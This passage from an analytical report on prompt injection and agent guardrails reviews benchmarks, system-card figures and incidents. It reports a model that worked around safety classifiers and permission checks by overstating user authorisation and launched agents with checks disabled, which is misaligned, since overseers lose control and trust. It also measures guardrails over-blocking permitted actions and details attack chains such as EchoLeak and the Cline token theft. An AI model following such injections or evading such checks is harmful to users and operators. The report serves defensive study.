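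On AgentDojo with Qwen3.5-27B, these messages succeeded in 33.8% of cases, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's stock attack. The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 67.4%, but in the detailed results that number is the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack. Most of the improvement came from persuasive writing. In a separate comparison, messages with both a real detail and persuasive rewriting succeeded 44.6% of the time. Removing the rewriting lowered the rate to 29.5%, while removing the detail lowered it to 38.0%, a drop of about seven percentage points. An injection detector reduced the success rate of the full attack from 44.6% to 6.2%, while marking outside text with delimiters reduced it only to 27.6%.

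The earlier conversations were five-message exchanges written by a language model, so real ones might be more or less useful to attackers. The attack also requires access that most strangers don't have. Someone who had taken over the user's email account would have it, and could mention matters the user had left unfinished.

### New facts that should change the decision

In all the tests so far, a guardrail does well by keeping to its decision. Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether models change their decision when new context changes which action is safest. They gave 12 models multiple-choice dilemmas in which one action is normally the safest, then added an update that made that action harmful and another one better, without changing the options. The 351 safety items covered conflicts between an AI system's survival and human safety, competing claims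 on a limited resource, and pressure to reach a goal through deception. For comparison, they made similar updates to 200 everyday questions from two commonsense benchmarks.

Their main measure, the Brittle Safety Rate (BSR), counts only items that a model answered correctly before the update:

BSR = (items answered correctly before the update on which the model keeps its old answer) ÷ (all items answered correctly before the update)

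For example, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right action in 120 of the 125 resource dilemmas. After the update, it chose the same action in 108 of those 120, for a BSR of 90%. An ordinary safety test would have recorded only its initial score of 96%.

| Model | BSR, safety items | BSR, commonsense items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 10.7% |
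| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.6% | 21.8% |
| Average of all 12 models | 32.4% | 15.1% |

The BSR was higher on safety items for every model, though in Qwen3-32B the difference was less than one point. Choi and Kwon conclude that safety training has made models rigid in a way that general weakness at handling new information doesn't explain. The difference between the averages supports this, but it doesn't measure the effect of safety training precisely. The researchers did not match the commonsense questions to the dilemmas for difficulty or number of options. A model that answered at random after the update would have a BSR of 25% on the safety items, and 33% and 20% on the two commonsense sets. Human reviewers also judged about 6% of a sample of updated items invalid, so some "brittle" answers may have been reasonable.

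The multiple-choice format also rules out some of the best responses. An agent that is told of an emergency might check a second sensor, pause the process without deleting anything, or call a person. If none of these is among the options, the model has to choose between fully accepting the update and ignoring it.

The researchers let models answer freely and examined 121 failures. Nearly all the models had understood the update. In 76% of the failures, the model said that it would refuse this type of action whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 14 of its 21 failures (67%), compared with 3% of failures across nine other models.

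Choi and Kwon regard Claude's suspicion as excessive, partly because it never appeared on the commonsense questions. But someone planting text in an agent's inbox could write the same kind of update. A model that accepted every update would score very well on BSR, but it would also accept the invented approvals in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails. Choi and Kwon acknowledge that their test doesn't measure the error of trusting false updates, and they warn against training models to lower their BSR without also testing their resistance to manipulation.

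### Guardrails that see only the action

The same researchers wrote 24 scenarios to test guardrails on agents instead of testing models on dilemmas. The scenarios involve running servers, managing data, making payments and controlling machinery. In one, a process is writing heavily to a file server when a routine backup is due, and the cautious choice is to log the activity and wait for a person. Then a monitor shows that the process has overwritten more than 4,000 files in 90 seconds and is giving them a new extension, as ransomware does. Waiting would now be harmful, so the agent should stop the process.

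Each guardrail evaluated the outdated cautious action, which it should now block, and the correct intervention, which it should allow. Three guardrails received only the proposed action, while the fourth also received the current readings.

| Guardrail | Harmful waiting caught | Correct interventions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Text-matching rules | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
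| Language model with a fixed policy | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| Language model with the current state | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The zeros follow almost directly from the design. "Log and wait" is right before the monitor's report and wrong after it, but a guardrail given only those words can't distinguish the two cases. They are like the indistinguishable states in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, except that here the developer can supply the missing information.

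The perfect score in the last row is less certain. If the 24 scenarios were a random sample, the score would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 86%, but the researchers wrote the scenarios to have one clear answer. Choi and Kwon describe the result as an upper bound because the guardrail received the same decisive clue as the agent. When they replaced the guardrail's language model with another, the guardrail still caught every case but wrongly blocked one correct intervention. In practice, a guardrail would have to find the relevant reading among many others and verify that an attacker hadn't forged it.

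### Whether better guardrail decisions make agents safer

A guardrail can also be too quick to block harmless actions that don't help with the user's task. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) uses three labels to distinguish these actions from unsafe ones. The guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current screen and the agent's next action, and classifies the action as allowed, unrelated (off-task but harmless) or unsafe. Of 324 actions, human annotators labeled 80 allowed, 116 unrelated and 128 unsafe.

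Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed with them on 79.9% of the actions, GPT-5.1 on 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60.2%. These figures somewhat understate how well the guardrails would work in use. The software blocks both unrelated and unsafe actions, so confusing the two labels lowers accuracy but doesn't change what the agent can do.

The clearest evidence of over-blocking comes from 49 actions that the annotators had labelled as allowed, all from ordinary, harmless runs. Gemini allowed all 49, but GPT-5.1 would have blocked six and Claude would have blocked 13. An agent may need dozens of actions to finish a task, so even GPT-5.1's 12% error rate would interrupt most long tasks at least once.

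OSGuard also includes a sensitivity test with 45 complete tasks. Each task keeps the user's instruction from an existing benchmark but adds something to the computer that the agent should leave alone. For example, an agent asked to clear the user's YouTube history has to keep the other browsing records stored next to it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete all the original tasks. It completed 28 of the altered versions safely. In the other 17, it did what the user asked but also caused harm, such as deleting the extra records.

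Adding Gemini as a guardrail hardly changed this. The agent still finished 28 tasks safely, it finished 15 unsafely, and the guardrail stopped the other two after rejecting several proposed actions. Compared with the earlier runs, the guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe one, but it also stopped one that had been safe. Differences this small could be due to chance. Gemini's high overall accuracy was also misleading here, because it correctly judged only half of the individual actions from tasks with such hazards.

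One possible remedy is to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. A language model predicted what would happen after each proposed action. In one setting, the agent could choose whether to consult the prediction. In another, the software blocked any action predicted to be dangerous and asked the agent to revise it. The table compares this enforced setting with no predictions. The first two measures are scores out of 100 on the digital tasks, and the last is the percentage of household runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

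| Model | Safety score | Task completion score | Safe success, household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Enforced forecasts improved the safety score on digital tasks for all four models, a better result than the paper's title suggests. On household tasks they helped only Gemini. They used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household ones. Optional forecasts helped less, and lowered the safety score on digital tasks for Qwen and GLM.

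Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecasts with bad ones to see whether their content mattered. With irrelevant text in place of each explanation, Qwen's safety score on the digital tasks was 3.5 points higher than with genuine forecasts, but its completion score was 10.5 points lower. Reversing the forecasts, so that safe actions looked dangerous and dangerous ones looked safe, raised the safety score to 90.1 but lowered the completion score to 13.7, so the reversed forecasts would look best if judged on safety score alone.

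### A consistency test for one request

Suppose a developer tests an office assistant with a request to email the staff payroll file to an outside accounting firm. The guardrail should block the request because the company's supplier register doesn't list the firm as approved to receive payroll data. The developer writes five variants that leave the risk unchanged: a Spanish translation, a paraphrase, a version in JSON, the original after ten unrelated messages, and the original relayed by a scheduling agent. The relayed version carries the same risk because the scheduling agent has no authority to approve the transfer.

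The guardrail should allow the request in two further cases. In the first, the request is the same, but the register now lists the firm as the company's auditor, with approval to receive payroll data. Only the finance department can edit the register, so the listing is better evidence than a claim in an email. In the second, a legitimate request serves as a control: the user asks the assistant to send the same firm a public brochure. A guardrail that blocks the brochure is probably reacting to the outside address.

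The assistant's decisions may depend on what else is in the mailbox, and may also vary by chance. The developer therefore creates 40 simulated mailboxes and runs every version five times in each. The decision made in at least three of the five runs counts as the guardrail's decision for that mailbox. The developer also runs the original request a second time in the same way to measure how often decisions change by chance, which brings the total to 1,800 runs. The figures below are invented to show how the analysis works.

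| Version | Right decision | Mailboxes where the guardrail blocks | Changes from block to allow | Changes from allow to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Block | 37 of 40 | – | – |
| Original, second set of runs | Block | 37 of 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Spanish | Block | 29 of 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | Block | 36 of 40 | 2 | 1 |
| JSON | Block | 35 of 40 | 3 | 1 |
| After ten unrelated messages | Block | 31 of 40 | 7 | 1 |
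| Relayed by another agent | Block | 33 of 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Firm approved in the register | Allow | 26 of 40 | 11 | 0 |
| Public brochure | Allow | 6 of 40 | – | – |

The Spanish version lowers the number of blocks by eight, but the last two columns are more useful because they show how many decisions changed in each direction. Each mailbox provides a matched pair, and McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If translation had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as in a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 in 12 tosses is about 4%.

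That would usually count as significant, but the developer has tested five variants, and testing more variants makes it more likely that one will look bad by chance. A simple correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by five, which gives 1%. The Spanish result doesn't meet that threshold, and neither does the split of 7 to 1 after ten unrelated messages, which would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The sensible next step is to test these two variants in more mailboxes, since a real drop of 20 percentage points in Spanish would be serious.

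Five runs in one mailbox are likely to agree with each other, so treating the 200 runs of each version as independent results would exaggerate the strength of the evidence. The developer should still report how often individual runs fail. In this table, a guardrail that blocks the request in three runs out of five counts as blocking it, but a user who tries twice has a good chance of getting the file sent.

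When the register shows that the firm has approval, the guardrail still blocks the request in 26 of the 37 mailboxes where it blocked the original, or 70%, calculated by analogy with the Brittle Safety Rate. The guardrail is therefore much better at keeping a decision than at changing it, and further training on attacks could easily make this worse.

The brochure control has a false-positive rate of 15% (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 30%). One control is too few to show what causes the errors. The developer could add others that mention payroll without sending anything, or that send the payroll file to someone inside the company who is allowed to see it. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale by pairing each harmful conversation from the *Unsafer in Many Turns* benchmark with a benign one that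 uses the same tools.

A developer can find a fault by testing a single request, but would need many different requests to measure how consistent the guardrail is in general. Each request would count as one pair, however many times the developer runs it. False positives would deserve particular attention because most requests in an office are legitimate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the guardrail wrongly blocks 15% of the others, it will block about 150 legitimate requests for every harmful one it receives.

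## What developers report about their own products

Unlike most outsiders, companies that sell agents can attack a model on its own, repeat the attack on the finished product with its guard models switched on, and measure how much protection the guard models add. Some publish the results in a system card, a document released with a new model to describe its abilities and safety tests. Most of the detailed figures on prompt injection come from Anthropic's cards, so they are largely one company's account of its own products.

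### Training the model

In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed a training method called the instruction hierarchy, which teaches the model to respect the ranking described in the first section, with the system prompt first and tool output last. They generated examples in which a lower-ranked instruction was either compatible or in conflict with the higher-ranked ones. They then trained the model to follow the compatible instructions and answer as if the conflicting ones weren't there. For example, a translation assistant should follow a user's request for a formal tone but ignore a line in the document that tells it to write a poem instead. OpenAI has since built the ranking into its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's own instructions at the top and, by default, gives no authority to instructions in tool outputs.

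The ranking helps only if each piece of text enters at the right level. A developer who copies a customer's email into the system prompt gives the customer's words the developer's authority. OpenAI's developer guide *Safety in building agents* warns that some workflows are more vulnerable than others, and advises care with user input and with calls to tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to outside software. Even when text is in the right place, the model has to identify its source, and Ye and colleagues found that models do this largely by the text's style.

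Developers also train models on specific attacks. ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, and its agent mode can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company explains that it uses reinforcement learning to power an automated attacker, which looks for weaknesses before outsiders exploit them. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* outlines the process:

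1. Language models act as attackers and learn to find injections that unfold over long tasks with many steps.
2. When they discover a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated version of the agent to resist it.
3. OpenAI also uses the records of the attack to improve its monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and the software around the agent.

This resembles the reinforcement-learning attack in Nasr and colleagues' study, except that the defender runs it and can respond. The process protects against attacks that OpenAI's attacker can find, but someone who searches differently may find others. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company believes prompt injection attacks may never be fully solved.

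Google and Anthropic both train their models on examples of prompt injection. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that it had generated injections automatically and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 to ignore them and continue with the user's task. Anthropic shows Claude simulated web pages containing injections and rewards it for recognising the injections and refusing to follow them.

In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into helping. For example, an email that gives a plausible reason to forward a file may contain nothing that looks like an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged approvals work in the same way, and training a model to spot suspicious wording would do little against them.

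### Protection around the model

Because training doesn't stop every attack, developers add guardrails outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two. Prompt injection probes check tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A second classifier blocks tool calls it labels dangerous. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, combines the two in auto mode, now its default.

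In the planted-email example, a probe would check the marketing email when it arrived, and the classifier would check the call to mark the deadline warning as read. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and the misses were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if both layers missed the same attacks, 10% would get through. The misses probably overlap somewhat, because an attacker who asks for something routine can make both the email and the resulting tool call look ordinary.

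Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September with two more safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). One is a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, and the other is an open-source sandbox that security teams can inspect. A sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program can reach, so it can limit the damage even when every classifier misses the attack.

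While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled. These incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. Because a busy agent produces many outputs, even incidents this rare show why permission checks should run where the agent can't switch them off.

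### Results by surface and safeguard

The September card reports two tests that cover coding. Both come from Gray Swan, but they use very different attackers.

The first is an enlarged version of the benchmark behind the July figures above. It contains 1,804 fixed attacks across 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose the attacks from its public competitions because they worked on many models. The second uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human attackers. Shade makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios.

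The table also includes three older sets of results. VentureBeat took the figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 card. The browser figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic. A dash means the table has no figure for that combination.

| Model | Surface | Attacker | Attempts allowed | ASR without added safeguards | ASR with them |
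|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Tool use | Fixed attacks | 15 | 0.0% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Fixed attacks | 15 | 0.3% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Computer use | Fixed attacks | 15 | 4.1% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Shade | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Coding | Shade | 200 per scenario | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39% of attempts, 11 of 40 scenarios |
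| Sonnet 5 | Coding | Shade | 200 per scenario | 0.3% of attempts, 7 of 40 scenarios | 0.09% of attempts, 5 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5 | Browser | Anthropic's browser test | – | 3.7% | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Adaptive | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Adaptive | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |

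Computer use has been a persistent weakness. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but attacks eventually succeeded in most of the computer-use test. Fable 5.1 was far more resistant, but most of the successful fixed attacks on it were also in computer use. The same was true of Haiku 5.5, a small model Anthropic released in October, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

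The Anthropic card for Opus 4.6 treats coding and computer use as separate tests, so the scenarios may differ as well as the interface. VentureBeat therefore overstates the results when it describes them as what happens when the same attack moves from coding to a graphical interface. The computer-use test may also have been small, since its figures of 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. If there were only 14, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios in which the attack succeeded from 11 to 8.

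Fable 5.1's coding results depend even more on the attacker. With 15 tries, the fixed attacks had a 0.3% chance of success. Shade succeeded at least once in 31 of its 40 scenarios, or 78%. Shade made more attempts, which explains some of the difference, but more than 9% of its individual attempts also succeeded. A buyer who saw only the 0.3% benchmark figure would conclude that Fable 5.1 was almost immune to injection while coding.

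The two tests also rank models differently. Fable 5.1 did best of any model on the fixed attacks, but it was much easier for Shade to break than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade best, yet in July the fixed attacks succeeded against it almost three times as often as against Opus 5. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it may have learned techniques that work better on some of them than on others.

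Shade was trained on earlier models, so an attacker trained directly against Fable 5.1 and its probes might do better. But Shade also practised on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, an advantage few real attackers would have. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, and argues that real attackers don't know the exact setting and risk detection if they try repeatedly.

### How much the safeguards add

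With probes on, the share of Shade's attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 fell by 78%, but the number of scenarios Shade could break fell by only 42%, from 31 to 18. The success rate per attempt matters more when an attacker plants a single email, while the number of breakable scenarios matters more when the attacker can practice beforehand.

Probes made little measurable difference to Sonnet 5. When the model did not reason before acting, Shade succeeded in about 12 of 8,000 attempts (0.15%) without probes and about 16 of 8,000 (0.20%) with them, and the number of broken scenarios rose from four to seven. The increase could easily be due to chance, but a protection that works well on one model may not help another as much.

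Anthropic gives a clearer comparison for browser agents. It tested four models against the same kind of attacker under three levels of protection, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts for each figure.

| Model | Model only | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
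| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards reduced the attack success rate by 5% to 22%, while the improved ones reduced it by 80% to 86%. The choice of safeguards therefore mattered more than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the improved safeguards was four times as resistant as Opus 4.5 without them. A company that builds its own browser agent on Opus 4.5 may not get the 1.4% rate, because Anthropic measured it with safeguards added for its own browser extension.

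These percentages include only attacks that the model encountered, so an agent that failed to reach the page with the planted text was not counted as having resisted the attack.

In Anthropic's July 2026 browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of the 129 scenarios. This evidence is too weak to support the suggestion in The Decoder's headline that the problem may have been solved. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a model with a true failure rate of about 2% could still score zero. The attacks may also have been out of date. In the September tests, Anthropic generated its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried them on newer models, which can't reveal weaknesses unique to the newer models. If the July test used the same method, its result shows that Opus 5 resists attacks designed for an older model.

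OpenAI made a similar point about its own tests in a different context. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it revised the alignment section to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Refusing the user's own requests

Anthropic also tests whether its agents refuse harmful requests from users. It gave Claude Code 61 malicious requests, such as to write malware, and 61 permitted ones, such as to analyse the results of a security test, and ran each one ten times. A separate computer-use test contained 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and the mass production of abusive content.

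| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Harmful computer-use tasks refused | Permitted security requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 85.7% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 85.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 84.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 93.8% | 99.7% |

Opus 5 refused the fewest malicious requests as a coding agent and the most when it controlled a computer. This may reflect inconsistent guardrails, but the table can't establish that because the two tests contained different requests. Opus 5 may be stricter about surveillance than about malware. Anthropic could find out by giving the agent the same harmful task with a command line and with a graphical interface, as in the matched pairs in earlier sections.

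Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model completed permitted security requests at the highest rate of the models tested and refused malicious ones at the lowest. Help Net Security adds that Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, refused more of the harmful computer-use tasks than Opus 5.5 did. Most of these tests left out the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so they measure the model's own refusals and may exaggerate how often a real user would succeed with a harmful request.

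In a separate audit, Mythos 5.1 also accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. This weakness could matter for prompt injection as well, because a planted email can contain the same kind of claim.

### Which figures can be compared

Comparisons are safest between models tested at the same time on the same benchmark. On the September benchmark, Fable 5.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. With a single attempt, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in only five of 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 0.02% to 0.16%, which is still below the 0.4% for Opus 5.

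The September figures can't be compared directly with the July ones, because Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks in between. Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts in July and 4.8% in September, although the model was the same. Mythos 5 had a rate of 2.6% in July, and Fable 5, the public version of the same model, had 6.5% in September. Both rates rose by a factor of about two and a half, which suggests that the new test was harder for models in general. On the July benchmark, the rate fell by more than half between Opus 4.8 (5.5%) and Opus 5 (2.0%). Comparing the July result for Opus 4.8 with the September result for Opus 5 (4.8%) would hide most of that drop.

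In another change, the older Opus 4.8 answers when one of Anthropic's cybersecurity or biology classifiers blocks a request to Fable 5.1. This happened in about half of the coding runs and 23% of runs overall, so the September figures describe the public product more than the new model. The substitution seems to have made little difference, since the success rate was 0.06% when Opus 4.8 answered and 0.07% when Fable 5.1 did.

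For Fable 5, the corresponding rates were 1.13% and 1.43%, but the benchmark's headline figure for a single attempt is 0.6%. An average of all runs would fall between 1.13% and 1.43%, so the headline figure must be calculated differently, perhaps by giving each scenario equal weight. The difference doesn't affect the ranking, but two percentages for the same model on the same test may have different denominators.

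Anthropic also corrected an error in its earlier cards. Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude 5 models "without thinking", meaning the model acted without reasoning first, but a change in the default settings had left reasoning on. Comparisons of the two modes in those cards are therefore unreliable, although the September results use the correct settings.

Comparisons between companies need more caution. On the September benchmark, the best model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested Claude without its injection probes but tested competing models through their public services, which may have had extra protection, and this would favour the competitors. Anthropic also left out models that participants had attacked in the recent competitions, because attackers had tailored their text to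 those models, which made them look worse. Claude's lead is too large for these details to explain, but it applies to attacks that transfer between models. There are no equivalent Shade results for Gemini or GPT models to show whether the lead would hold against a trained attacker.

OpenAI's and Google's claims are harder to use. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT‑5.6 Sol". On the July benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 20.0% within 15 attempts. The description would fit a model with an ASR of 10% or one with an ASR of 2%, but a developer might reasonably let only the second read email unsupervised. VentureBeat found that Google's card for Gemini 3 also claimed an improvement without giving absolute rates.

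Anthropic's own reports show that its models' resistance to prompt injection hasn't improved with every release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 describes that model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic then reported large gains in resistance for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing, and Opus 5.5 did at least about as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company that switches its agent to a new model should retest the agent rather than assume it is safer.

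### What outside testers have confirmed

Anthropic's results carry more weight than those of a purely internal test because Gray Swan ran the benchmark. UK AISI and CAISI helped create it, but that doesn't mean they confirmed the scores, and Anthropic decided which results to publish. The best outside support for Claude's lead is still the 2025 Arena, where the models were anonymous.

Government institutes have also tested agent hijacking, their term for indirect prompt injection against agents. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo. The benchmark's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and UK AISI then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The model is now old,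 but the result independently supports the warning in Anthropic's card that fixed attacks can give a false sense of security.

In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on the American frontier models it tested. CAISI is an American agency comparing American products with a Chinese rival, so a test by another country's institute would make the finding more convincing. Both studies used older models in simulated settings, so neither covered Anthropic's current probes or auto mode. The evidence for how well those work still comes from Anthropic and Gray Swan.

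## Incidents, disclosed vulnerabilities and scans of the web

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated inboxes, websites and code. Evidence from real products comes in three kinds, which news reports often don't distinguish. In a few cases, an attacker used planted text to harm somebody. In others, researchers showed that an attack worked on a product in use, then told the company. Security companies have also searched the web for planted text, usually without knowing whether any agent followed it.

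### An attack with victims: Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. Its developers used an automated agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports on the project's GitHub page, where almost anyone can post one. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could redirect this agent, and that an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. The attacker could do this by having the agent tamper with stored files that were later loaded by the nightly release process, which had the credentials.

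According to AI Productivity, Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and disclosed it publicly on 9 February, and Cline fixed it within 30 minutes of the disclosure. On 17 February, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. In a security advisory reproduced by the security company Miggo, Cline attributes this to a compromised publishing token. For about eight hours, anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. Cline then released a clean version and revoked the token.

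The attack came eight days after the fix. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigator's account, the attacker had found Khan's test of the flaw before he published it, and used the same weakness to steal Cline's secrets. Fixing the bug-sorting agent would not have cancelled a token that the attacker had already copied.

The altered package was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to figures from the security company StepSecurity in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from a blog post that counts each download as a separate machine. The number of machines can be much lower than the number of downloads, because automated build systems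 download packages repeatedly and one developer may install the same package several times.

The harm could have been worse, since the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware. According to the advisory, OpenClaw is not malicious and the rest of the package matched the previous release. But OpenClaw is an agent with full access to the machine, and it was installed without the owner's consent. The victims were customers of the company that ran the agent the attacker manipulated. They had never used that agent themselves, so no setting on their own assistants would have protected them.

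A second victim's report comes from Coding Eagles, a small website that says it found malware on one of its development machines in June 2026. It says a software package brought the malware in and used prompt injection to make the site's coding agent spread it. The site attributes the attack to PolinRider, a campaign linked to North Korea's Lazarus Group that has infected more than 1,900 GitHub repositories. That number covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't show how often coding agents spread the malware. The report is one victim's own account, so it is weaker evidence than the Cline case, where the vendor and outside investigators both published details.

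Researchers have found similar vulnerabilities in other coding agents. The Hacker News describes a May 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs, where a public GitHub issue led an agent to read a private repository and leak its contents. In later tests, text in issues and proposed code changes made Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot leak their own secrets, despite guardrails GitHub had added. These were demonstrations in shipping products, with no known victims.

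### EchoLeak: from an email to a data leak

The best-documented demonstration is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chat history. In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could use a single email to make Copilot leak private data.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the attack, which had to get past a different guardrail at each step.

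| Step | Guardrail | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's email reaches the mailbox | A classifier that looks for prompt injections | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| An employee asks Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieves the email | None that separated outside mail from company files | The email covered many common office topics, so it matched many questions |
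| Copilot puts private data into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed some of the ways to write a link |
| The browser tries to load an image from that address | A list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| The employee reads the answer | References to the sources Copilot used | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

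The classifier's failure is the hardest to fix, because a request to compile some files looks normal in an office email and the classifier could not reliably detect that the sender meant it for Copilot. The failures of the link filter and the list of approved sites were ordinary web-security bugs, and Microsoft could have fixed either one without improving the model. Blocking every way to send data out would have removed one part of Willison's lethal trifecta and kept the attacker from receiving any data.

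Security researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. But the attack works only if the victim asks Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email. Ravia reports that questions on various topics did this but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many emails an attacker would have had to send.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the Copilot attack of that name as the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. The claim holds only if we exclude attacks that need a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on Copilot that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. It also began with an email and made Copilot search the inbox, but the user had to click a link before any data left.

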